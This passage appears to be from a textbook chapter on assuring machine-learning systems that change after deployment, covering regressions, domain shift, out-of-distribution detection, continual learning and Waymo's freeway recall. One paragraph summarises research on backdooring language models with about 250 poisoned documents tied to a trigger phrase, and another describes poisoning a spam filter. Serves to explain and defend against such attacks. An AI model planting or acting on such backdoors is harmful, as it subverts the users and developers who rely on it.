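Suppose the delivery robot's old braking policy violates its specification in 40 of 10,000 recorded situations, and an updated policy does so in 25. The update is better on average, but it may have fixed 30 of the old failures and added 15 new ones, which software engineers call regressions. The operators may have learned to work around the old failures, for instance by keeping the robot off one steep driveway, but nobody knows to avoid the new ones. The new failures may also be serious enough to outweigh the fixes, for example if the robot used to bump into parked bicycles and now collides with toddlers.

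Regressions are easy to find in language models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, which is close to chance, but it got better at questions that require several linked facts. GPT-3.5 moved in the opposite direction on both tasks. The models are long out of date, but the design is still useful because only the model version changed between tests.

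Developers can reduce the problem by training a new model for consistency with the old one as well as for accuracy. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) counted the cases that an old model got right and its successor got wrong. Adding a component trained for compatibility cut these cases by up to 40 per cent in the move from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2, but most remained.

Regressions also weaken old test results by an amount engineers can sometimes calculate. For example, the self-landing aircraft's 3,000 successful test landings put its failure rate below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because at that rate the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

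Now suppose an update changes the aircraft's behaviour in at most 2 per cent of the landings that it will make in service, say those with a strong tailwind. The old results still hold for the other 98 per cent. For the changed landings there is no evidence at all, so in the worst case every one of them fails:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of landings changed ≤ 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%

The update may well have made the aircraft safer, but the upper bound that the manufacturer can put on its failure rate is now 21 times higher. A further 150 successful landings in strong tailwinds would reverse most of this increase, while another 150 in calm weather would hardly help. The tailwind tests would put the failure rate in those conditions below 2 per cent. Since only 2 per cent of all landings take place in such conditions, they would add just 0.04 percentage points to the overall bound,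 for a total of about 0.14 per cent. The confidence in this total would be at least 90 per cent instead of 95, because either of the two bounds it combines could be wrong.

Without new tests, ten updates that each change a different 2 per cent of landings raise the bound to 20.1 per cent. Engineers can calculate the bound only if they know what share of behaviour has changed. They can estimate that share by running the old and new versions on recorded inputs and counting the disagreements, but the recordings may lack the rare situations that matter most. An adaptive controller that changes a gain changes its response to almost every input, so the bound for such a controller rises to 100 per cent unless a proof or an analysis shows that the changes are harmless.

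By the same arithmetic, the X-15-3's 64 earlier flights would only have supported a claim that it would be lost on fewer than about 4.6 per cent of flights, even if those 64 flights had all been typical and independent.

### Accepting only updates that are no worse

In safe policy improvement, a developer keeps the old policy until there is evidence from data that the new one is at least as good. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a version in which the user chooses a minimum score and an acceptable probability of error. The algorithm uses some of the data to find a promising new policy and the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on its score. If the bound is below the minimum, the algorithm keeps the old policy.

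The method is attractive because all the data can come from the old policy, so nobody has to try out the new one on the street. Suppose the delivery robot's old policy brakes gently in 20 per cent of encounters and hard in 80 per cent, while the new one would brake gently in 60 per cent and hard in 40. Gentle braking would be three times as common under the new policy and hard braking half as common, so the algorithm gives each recorded gentle stop a weight of 3 and each hard stop a weight of 0.5. The weighted average estimates how the new policy would have scored.

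The weights also make the estimate less certain. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the old policy has a long record of scoring 0.80, and the new policy's estimated score is 0.85. With 1,000 recorded trips and one braking decision per trip, a standard 95 per cent lower bound for the new policy is about 0.73. This is below 0.80, so the algorithm rejects the new policy. The algorithm would need about 5,400 trips to accept the same estimate. If each trip involved two such decisions, a single trip could count nine times, and the algorithm would need about 48,500 trips. Sharper statistical bounds need less data, but long chains of decisions still require a lot of it.

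The old policy must also have sometimes taken the actions that the new one prefers, and the log must record how likely the old policy was to take them. A robot that always brakes hard provides no information about gentle braking, however many trips it makes. The street must also stay much the same, because the bound applies to the conditions in which the robot collected the data.

The guarantee usually covers the average score, so an update can pass the test and still make performance worse in some cases. A developer can apply the same test to the collision rate, or separately to the system's performance on children, cyclists and wheelchair users. Each additional test needs enough data of its own, which may take years to collect for rare accidents.

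### Misleading experience from an adversary

All these methods assume that the system learns from accurate data. In the earlier example, a sensor that read slightly too low during quiet flight pushed the controller's gain towards 11 times its proper value. An adversary who could falsify the reading could cause the same error on purpose, then wait for the pilot's next large command. Tate and colleagues warn about this kind of problem, where a system is taught bad habits when the stakes are low.

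*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a learning spam filter, using e-mails full of ordinary words. Once users had marked these messages as spam, the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. The attack made the filter useless even when the adversary controlled only 1 per cent of the training messages. A more targeted version could stop a victim from receiving one particular e-mail.

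Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a larger supply of clean data did not dilute the effect of poisoned data on language models. About 250 planted documents were enough to make a model misbehave when given a trigger phrase. This number stayed roughly the same for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

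A developer can test each update on trusted examples and reject it if performance falls. This would catch an attack that ruins the whole filter, but it could miss one that makes the filter block a single e-mail or respond to a secret phrase, because such changes hardly affect the average. It could miss an accidental regression for the same reason. Developers therefore also need to control who can supply experience and how much any one source can change.

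### Why the problem lies in the requirements

Civil aircraft software has to satisfy a demanding standard called DO-178, or an alternative that the FAA accepts. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) goes through the DO-178 objectives for one example, an adaptive flight controller. The FAA funded the study, numbered TC-16/4, but it does not represent FAA policy.

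Their incomplete table records which objectives are difficult to satisfy and why, but they did not find that the controller failed any of them outright. Testers would struggle to cover all the values that the controller might learn, since even a single parameter with a limited range can take infinitely many. They might not know the correct result of a test either, because it depends on what the controller has already learned. It is also hard to show that the software contains no unintended functions, or to find the most memory and computing time it could need. Thoroughness is usually measured by the share of the program's code that the tests have run, but this does not help much because the same code behaves differently once the parameters have changed. Other objectives, such as producing the executable program or keeping software components separate, appeared to be no harder than usual.

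Jacklin had reached a similar conclusion eight years earlier. He judged that six of 25 kinds of evidence the standard calls for are harder to provide for adaptive software, including the requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. The two assessments differ on some details. For example, Wilkinson and colleagues expected difficulty in tracing requirements through to the code, but Jacklin did not.

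Both found a problem that starts before testing, in the requirements. DO-178 checks that software meets its requirements, assuming they are correct and complete. Engineers can specify how a conventional controller should respond to a given input, but the correct response for an adaptive controller depends on what has happened to the aircraft, so the requirements have to limit the learning itself. In the simplified example, they might state that *k* must stay between 0.5 and 3, that the error must fall below a tenth of the command within two seconds, and that the controller must return to a fixed gain if either condition fails. Engineers could then try to prove that the controller meets these requirements for every permitted value of *k*, instead of testing the values one by one.

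Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommended that developers begin with a safety case, derive requirements for the learning from it, and only then apply the software standard, relying more on mathematical analysis and less on tests. A monitor in the aircraft would check that the assumptions continued to hold. They thought this approach could fit within existing regulations. However, engineers had no method for dividing the possible learned values into a manageable number of groups, so that one test could stand for a whole group, and no way to measure how much of the range of values they had verified.

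## Handling a wider range of inputs

A system may need to learn even when its function and specification stay the same, because it meets inputs that its designers left out. The delivery robot must stop 0.3 metres short of a person on snow, as on dry ground, but none of its 2,000 test stops were on snow. Its developers need to know whether it will stop at that distance on snow, and someone has to approve its use there.

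### How an input domain grows

The simplest way to widen a system's range of inputs is to add a new condition that its existing sensors can record. Snow changes what the robot's cameras record, but a child in the snow still belongs to the same category, so engineers can photograph snowy streets, label the pictures with the existing categories and repeat the existing tests.

New kinds of object are harder because they may not fit the old categories, as with the oranges in Su's experiment. Sometimes a familiar object is just in a new position. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that a Waymo driverless taxi drove into a farmers' market. According to a city official, the car had treated a road-closure sign that had been moved as the edge of the road.

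A new sensor changes the form of the inputs. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, defines an input domain by the features that make up each input, such as the colour of each pixel in a picture. When a developer replaces a vehicle's cameras, those features change even if the vehicle drives the same streets. Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, has 13 cameras, five lidars (laser range-finders) and six radars, while its older Jaguars have 29 cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). Engineers cannot simply replay the Jaguars' recordings to test the Ojai, because the recordings lack what the new sensors would have picked up. Waymo also designed the Ojai's software to handle snow better, so if an Ojai fails on a snowy street, either the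 snow or the new sensors could be the cause.

A system can handle new inputs without learning from them. Suppose the delivery robot brakes correctly the first time it drives on gravel. Its parameters have not changed, and what it learned on pavements happens to work on gravel too, which is called generalisation. Because the robot is unchanged, its old test results still apply, and only its performance on gravel needs new tests. But the robot was not trained on gravel, so it is unclear whether it would also brake correctly on wet gravel or sand.

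Practising on snow changes a robot's parameters. Its developers know what it has practised on, but they must also repeat the tests on dry pavement, because the practice may have altered how it brakes there. In a new setting, a system may also keep its skills but no longer pursue its intended goal.

### A bound on errors with new inputs

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The result covers classifiers with two possible answers, such as "obstacle" and "clear":

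error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + ½ × divergence + *λ*

The divergence measures how much the old and new inputs differ in ways that are relevant to the models the developer could have chosen. Any two of these models disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs of models, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new inputs that any single model can achieve.

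Suppose the robot's classifier is wrong about 2 per cent of pictures from dry and wet pavements, and the divergence between those pictures and the snowy ones is 0.3. Suppose also that the best single model would be wrong about 0.4 per cent of the old pictures and 0.6 per cent of the snowy ones, so *λ* is 0.01. The bound is then

0.02 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.18

The classifier gets at most 18 per cent of the snowy pictures wrong. It may do much better, but these figures do not rule out a ninefold increase in its error rate.

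The proof is short. On snow, the classifier can be wrong only where the best single model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on snow can exceed their rate on the old pictures by at most half the divergence, because the divergence covers every pair of models. On the old pictures, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

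Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by mixing equal numbers of old and new pictures and training a second classifier, of a suitable type, to tell them apart. The divergence is 0 if the best such classifier does no better than chance, and 2 if it is always right. A divergence of 0.3 means that it is right only 57.5 per cent of the time. A developer who trains a poor classifier will underestimate the divergence and get a bound that is too low.

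In practice, a decent network can almost always tell a snowy street from a dry one, so the divergence is close to 2 and the bound exceeds 100 per cent, even if the robot handles snow well. The full theorem also adds a term for the risk that the sampled pictures are unrepresentative. This term depends on the models' VC dimension, the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small for a neural network, and a million pictures from each domain, the term is about 0.68 at 95 per cent confidence. That would raise the bound in the example from 18 to 86 per cent. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what a developer has to find out than for certifying a robot.

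One of those things is *λ*, which cannot be checked without labels from the new domain. Suppose the robot moves to a new town whose streets look exactly like those in the old one. In both towns, a fifth of the pictures show a red strip along the pavement. The strip is for pedestrians in the old town but for cyclists in the new one, where the robot must keep off it. The pictures are the same, so the divergence is zero. But any model that is right about a strip in one town is wrong about the same strip in the other, so *λ* is at least 0.2. A classifier that was right about every strip in the old town would be wrong about every strip in the new one, and no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the errors.

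Ben-David and colleagues handle this by assuming that some model does well in both domains. A developer who can get labels does not need that assumption. If the developer has 1,000 randomly chosen snowy pictures labelled and the classifier gets 30 wrong, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on snow is below about 4 per cent.

A learner can also train on labelled examples from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a weighted average of its errors on old and new inputs. If the new inputs have weight *α*, this average differs from the error on new inputs by at most (1 − *α*) × (½ × divergence + *λ*). In the example, the gap is at most 16 percentage points if the learner uses only old inputs, and 8 if it gives both domains equal weight. Putting more weight on a few new examples makes the result noisier, so the best weight depends on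 how many new examples there are and how much the domains differ. In a sentiment classification experiment, intermediate weights did better than using only one domain or counting every example equally.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A robot that cannot handle an input may still be safe if it detects that the input is unfamiliar and stops. Researchers call this kind of detection out-of-distribution detection. A typical detector gives each input a familiarity score and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. One simple score is the probability that the classifier gives to its top answer. For example, the robot might carry on when the classifier gives "bicycle" 98 per cent, but stop when a snow-covered shape gets 40 per cent for "bicycle", 35 for "bench" and 25 for "bin". However, networks can also give high probabilities to wrong answers when an input is unlike anything in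 their training data.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a good detector of them can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs but wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. A robot that stopped at every alarm would stop about once every 20 inputs, nearly always needlessly. Researchers often grade detectors by AUC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUC of 0.99, which is close to the maximum of 1 because AUC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

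Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also hard to learn, because the training data contain none. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn detection in every case. They count detection as learnable if the algorithm gets ever closer to the best achievable result as its training data grow, whatever unfamiliar inputs it later receives.

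Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect when they can look the same as familiar ones. Under snow, a bicycle and a barbecue may produce the same picture, so the best response depends on how common barbecues are, but the training data contain none. Fang and colleagues showed that even without such overlap, fully connected neural networks, a basic type, can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

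Digital pictures meet that condition, but this helps little in practice, because a training set can contain only a minute share of the possible pictures. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms. The results are more encouraging for pictures that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers need different detectors for different settings.

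*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that some of the negative results depend on a demanding definition of learnability. Roughly, uniform learnability requires a single amount of training data that is enough in every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount vary with the case. Several problems that are impossible under the uniform definition become learnable under the weaker one, and the paper provides algorithms for them. But because the amount of data needed then depends on the case, a manufacturer that doesn't know which case it is in may not know whether it has collected enough.

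A safe system needs to do more than recognise unfamiliar inputs. The Safety Critical Systems Club sets the objective that a system should *tolerate* inputs inconsistent with its training. A robot that recognises deep snow but then stops in the middle of a crossing has not met this objective.

Another approach checks the network's outputs instead of its inputs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The paper uses models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to calculate which sequences of position estimates guarantee that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. A monitor can check the network's estimates against these sequences without deciding whether a picture is familiar. But the guarantee depends on the models being accurate. If ice changes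 how the aircraft responds to steering, the guarantee may no longer apply, even if every picture looks normal.

### Adapting without labels

In test-time adaptation, a model learns during operation by adjusting its parameters to new inputs as they arrive. The inputs are unlabeled, so the model uses its own predictions in place of labels.

Suppose the delivery robot tells pavement from road by brightness. In daylight the pavement measures 60 and the road 40, give or take 1, and the robot classifies anything above 50 as pavement. After each stretch it averages the brightness of everything it classified as pavement, does the same for road, and moves its threshold to the midpoint of the two averages.

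At dusk both surfaces darken by 8, to 52 and 32. The original threshold of 50 still separates them, and the robot lowers it to 42. When the surfaces darken by another 8, to 44 and 24, the new threshold separates them and the robot lowers it to 34. The original threshold would now class both surfaces as road, so adaptation has extended the range of light in which the robot can work.

Then the robot turns a corner onto a brightly lit street, where the pavement has a brightness of 60 and the road 40. Both are above the threshold of 34, so it classifies both as pavement. If it sees equal amounts of each, its average for pavement becomes 50, while its average for road stays at 24 because it no longer classifies anything as road. The new threshold is 37, still below the road's brightness of 40. Further updates leave the threshold at 37, so the robot keeps classifying the road as pavement.

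Testers who restarted the robot with its original threshold before each test would never see this failure. The robot would work correctly in daylight and at dusk. In deep shade it would classify everything as road and not move, which is inconvenient but safe. The dangerous error appears only after a particular sequence of conditions, so tests of an adapting system have to include changes from one condition to another.

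Neural networks can fail in the same way. A common method adjusts their parameters to make their answers more confident. If the network gives a 60 per cent probability to "clear", the adjustment moves that figure towards 100 per cent whether or not the path is clear. In the extreme case, the network gives the same answer to every input with complete confidence, which is a perfect score on the measure the method optimises.

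Developers can limit the damage by ignoring uncertain answers, restricting how far the parameters move or periodically restoring the original parameters. Restoring them would fix the robot's problem on the bright street, but it would also erase what the robot had learned about dusk. None of these measures would help with the red strip, because the pictures contain no sign that the right answer has changed.

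### Waymo's move onto freeways

Waymo has extended its operational design domain several times, and its move onto freeways shows how hard it is to gather the right evidence. The company began offering freeway rides in 2025, and by 2026 they were available in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo decided to add freeways, and the cars did not extend their domain on their own.

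A freeway incident involving a Waymo car on 11 April 2026 led the company to review how its system handled closures. Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that five similar incidents followed in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Such incidents come in clusters partly because cars running the same software can make the same mistake on the same day.

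According to the recall filing, a car might enter a construction zone because it fails to recognise the zone or because it is "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A better detector of unfamiliar scenes would address the first problem, but it might not help if the car had recognised the zone and entered it anyway.

Waymo's general safety record gave little warning of the problem, because a car that drives through cones without hitting anything does not raise the crash rate, even if it frightens workers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over all its driverless miles. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* cites an estimate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix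 was 76 per cent below that of human drivers, though the institute acknowledged that such comparisons are difficult. At the time of the recall, federal data listed only four incidents on or near freeways in the Phoenix area, none of them in a construction zone.

Waymo resumed freeway service from 29 July. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had improved its software's performance around construction zones, including through "advanced scene recognition" and routing. Company officials also cited simulation and testing. These statements describe the work done, but not how often the updated cars still enter closed lanes.

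On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company said the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

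Evidence that the cars can handle closures should be measured by the number of closures they encounter rather than the miles they drive. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 100, a developer needs about 300 independent encounters without a failure. If a million freeway miles included only ten closures, all handled correctly, the developer could conclude with the same confidence only that the cars enter fewer than about 26 per cent of closures.

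### Who declares the new domain

In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo said it would extend its system to snow with the same systematic approach it had used to validate the system in rain, fog and sandstorms. The following March it released footage of its cars in six snowy locations. Hunt (2026), in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*, notes that the Philadelphia clip shows a lightly dusted, freshly ploughed street, though the cars faced tougher conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit. Footage can prove that a car is able to complete a trip in snow, but not how many other trips went wrong.

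Waymo kept to its plan to launch in Denver in 2026, although the winter was warm and dry while it was testing there. It told Denver7, in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026), that what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet, so its cars could draw on experience from snowier cities. That experience should help with driving on ice, which is slippery everywhere. But Waymo also told Hunt that it was still learning "how each city responds to snow", including closures and road maintenance, and data from Minneapolis can't show how Denver responds. In the terms of the bound, Waymo needed labels from the new domain.

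Colorado did not require any public official to assess the evidence. City officials told a council committee that Waymo had ticked a box certifying that its technology was safe, and that the state had licensed its cars as luxury limousines because it had no application form for autonomous vehicles. The service opened to the public in September 2026. In California, Waymo needed permission to expand. *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company received it in August for those two cities and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles. The DMV could also shrink the domain again, as it did in November. The developer proposes the new domain in both states, but only California has a regulator who can refuse it. The law on such changes varies further elsewhere.

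Developers usually declare a system's domain by place, which is a poor guide to the inputs the system will receive. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A large area of familiar-looking suburb may contain fewer new situations than one mile of freeway at night. Declaring "freeways" as part of the domain also includes every closure, police stop and flood that can occur on one.

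One advantage of setting limits by place is that they are easy to enforce. A car can keep off freeways by using its map. To keep out of construction zones, it needs an up-to-date list of every closure or a reliable way to recognise one, which Waymo's cars had lacked. The DMV's ban on all freeways was much broader than the problem, but the cars could follow it without having to recognise closures.

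A self-driving car may have to recognise for itself which conditions it can't handle, such as a flooded road. Waymo recalled its vehicles in spring 2026 after one drove onto a flooded road, and updated the software. It later paused service in Atlanta when another car did the same. In November, its cars blocked flooded intersections in San Francisco, apparently because they could not or would not drive through the water, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A car that recognises water also needs to avoid blocking traffic when it stops. Waymo suspended service in the city until the weather improved, so people ended up deciding when the cars should not drive.

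A manufacturer that wants to widen a domain should therefore provide labelled results for the new conditions, with the rare ones counted separately. It should also repeat the old tests if the parameters have changed, and show what the system does at the edge of its domain. The DMV's conditions for lifting the freeway ban are similar. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Testers can set up closures and police stops on a track, but not situations that nobody has specified, so the evidence for those has to come from how the cars behave when they meet something unfamiliar.

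## Learning new functions

When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, they violated an existing requirement, so it was clear what they should have done instead. Developers are in a harder position when a system learns a new function, because they have written no requirement for it.

### Telling a new function from an old one

A new function is a task that a system can carry out but that its specification does not list. In practice, a function is new if someone who has only the old specification cannot mark the behaviour right or wrong. By this test, opening doors is a new function for the delivery robot, but stopping on snow is part of an old one.

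It is less obvious whether a classifier that gains a class has learned a new function. In Su's simulation, a robot that knew only apples, bananas and cups formed a new category for oranges. If the specification requires the robot to give every object its usual name, "orange" is the right answer for an orange, and the robot has only extended an old function to new inputs. If the specification lists three permitted answers and says when each is right, someone has to amend it before anyone can test the fourth answer. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes learning that extends the domain of an existing task, as new classes do, from learning entirely new tasks with their own inputs and outputs.

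For safety, how the system responds to the new class matters more than the label. Suppose the delivery robot learns to recognise guide dogs. If it stops for them as it does for any other obstacle, the braking specification covers that behaviour. But if it starts ringing its bell to make them move, it has acquired a new function, even though the classifier has gained only one label.

Two known skills can also combine into a new function. The robot can drive, and it can extend its arm to hand over a parcel. Suppose it learns to drive with its arm out to push garden gates open. The braking specification defines the gap to a person as the distance from the robot's body, and the arm's specification limits only how hard the hand may press. If the arm reaches 0.4 metres ahead of the body, the robot can stop 0.3 metres short of someone, as required, and still hit them with its arm. Driving to a door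 and then handing over a parcel also combines two skills, but testers can judge it because "deliver the parcel" has its own requirements.

### Learning one task after another

The most direct way to add a function is to train the system on another task. Continual learning means doing this repeatedly while preserving the system's ability to do earlier tasks. Developers could retrain on all the tasks each time, but they would have to keep all the old data, and the amount of training would grow with every task. If they train only on the newest task, a neural network tends to abruptly lose its ability to do the older ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens because the tasks share parameters. For example, training a system to open doors can change parameters it needs for braking, and the door-opening loss does not measure the resulting damage.

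Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy called *elastic weight consolidation*, which adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = new-task loss + Σᵢ (*λ* / 2) × *Fᵢ* × (*wᵢ* − *aᵢ*)²

- *wᵢ* is the current value of parameter number *i*, and *aᵢ* is its value at the end of training on the old task. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between them.
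- *Fᵢ*, the parameter's Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter. Near the old values, it measures how sharply the old task's loss curves upwards when the parameter moves.
- *λ* sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.
- Σᵢ adds up the penalties for all the parameters.

The penalty pulls each parameter back toward its old value like a spring, and the springs are stiffest on the parameters that matter most for the old task.

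Suppose a robot has two parameters, both at 1. Braking depends heavily on the first (*F* = 10) and hardly at all on the second (*F* = 0.1). To open doors, the robot needs the two to add up to 4, and the new-task loss is the squared distance from that total. Training without the penalty raises both to 2, which increases the braking loss by about 5. With the penalty and *λ* = 1, the first parameter moves only to 1.02 and the second to 2.89. Their total is 3.91, and the braking loss rises by only 0.18. If *F* were 10 for both parameters, the total would reach only 2.57 and the robot would barely learn to open doors.

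Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network to read handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled differently for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Holding every weight equally close to its old value left too little freedom to learn the next task, while elastic weight consolidation let the network learn new tasks and retain old ones. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. With plain training, its total stayed below 1 out of 10. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned to play several games, though it also had a few parameters reserved for each game and a component that recognised the current game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on digit tasks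 that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly impairs new learning.

For a safety engineer, the weak point is *Fᵢ*. Developers estimate it from data on the old task, so it mostly reflects common situations. A parameter that matters only in situations that are rare in the data, such as a toddler running out from behind a parked van, may get a low *Fᵢ* and be only weakly protected from change. The penalty makes forgetting less likely but does not rule it out, so developers still need to repeat the old tests.

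Another remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. It works well on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), such models often forgot nothing on a set of standard simulated tasks when developers replayed 2 per cent of the training data. Smaller models trained from scratch forgot far more.

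*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) is more cautious and argues that existing evaluations systematically overestimate how well these models resist forgetting. Replay worked well on real-world data too, but only with the right settings, and the scaling of the robot's movements was crucial. Scaling could cause trouble if, for example, an output of 0.5 means half of the highest speed in the training data. If a new task raises that maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second, the same output drives the robot twice as fast, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

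The simulated study also found that a model that performs worse on an old task may still hold the underlying knowledge in its internal representation. This could help a developer restore a lost skill. But if the developer removed the skill for safety reasons, a failed test doesn't show that it is permanently gone.

### How DARPA measured retention and transfer

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up its Lifelong Learning Machines programme to produce systems that learn new tasks during use. At the time, preparing a learning system for a new kind of situation meant taking it out of service and retraining it. DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) also called for limits on learning that the system could not override, and for ways to monitor the system and intervene when necessary.

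Five teams built systems for simulated household robots, drones, road vehicles, open-world exploration and the strategy game StarCraft II. The evaluators alternated periods of learning with periods of testing, so that they could see how learning one task affected performance on the others. Baker and colleagues describe five measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | A task's later scores with its score when first learned (difference) | 0 |
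| Backward transfer | An old task's score after and before learning a new task (ratio) | 1 |
| Forward transfer | An unpractised task's score after and before learning another task (ratio) | 1 |
| Relative performance | The system with a specialist trained on one task (ratio) | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | How quickly the system and the specialist improve (ratio) | 1 |

If the delivery robot passes 90 per cent of its braking tests before it learns to open doors and 81 per cent afterwards, backward transfer is 0.9, which indicates interference. If learning to open doors raises its success rate with lift buttons from 10 to 20 per cent before it has practised pressing them, forward transfer is 2.

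Of 18 configurations of the five systems, 13 met the threshold for forward transfer but only three met the threshold for performance maintenance. The systems were much better at using old knowledge for new tasks than at keeping it intact. The thresholds were strict, since they counted any average loss as a failure, and many of the losses were small.

Stronger protection against forgetting did not always improve retention. In one study, a simulated car and motorcycle switched repeatedly between driving tasks. When the team cut the strength of its anti-forgetting mechanism, which plays much the same role as *λ*, to a tenth of its original value, performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Relative performance improved by about 30 per cent, but sample efficiency fell by half. The team thought strong protection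 had preserved half-learned versions of each task, which interfered when the vehicle returned to it.

Baker and colleagues also tried to measure how quickly a system recovers a skill after losing it. They abandoned the measure partly because some systems never recovered enough. An operator therefore can't assume that a little practice will restore a lost skill.

None of the five measures covers the limits and interventions that DARPA had asked for. They also require a score for every task, and the evaluators chose the tasks in advance. The measures can show that learning to open doors has made the robot worse at braking, but not that it has learned to ring its bell at dogs, because the evaluators don't score that behavior.

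### Skills that nobody named

Unsupervised skill discovery lets a system learn new functions without being given a list of tasks. In a common version, the training program gives the robot a random skill number, say from 1 to 8, and a second network predicts that number from where the robot goes. To compute the reward, the program divides the probability that the network gave to the correct number by 0.125, the probability of picking it at random, and takes the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.125 gives a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 2, so the robot learns eight behaviours that are easy to tell apart.

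This reward does not ensure that the behaviours are useful or safe. Skill 3 might be driving in circles, and skill 5 might be tipping the soup out. The developers have to watch each skill to find out what it does before they can decide what it should be used for. This takes an afternoon with eight skills, but it soon becomes impractical if the skills can vary continuously or run one after another.

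### Skills stored as programs

Software agents built on language models can gain functions without any change to their parameters by writing procedures and saving them for reuse. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, traces the practice from early code libraries, such as Voyager's in 2023, to packages of instructions and scripts that agents now use to operate websites, computers and phones. Voyager played the building game Minecraft and chose its own practice goals. It wrote each skill as code, ran it in the game and, if it worked, stored it under a description in ordinary language.

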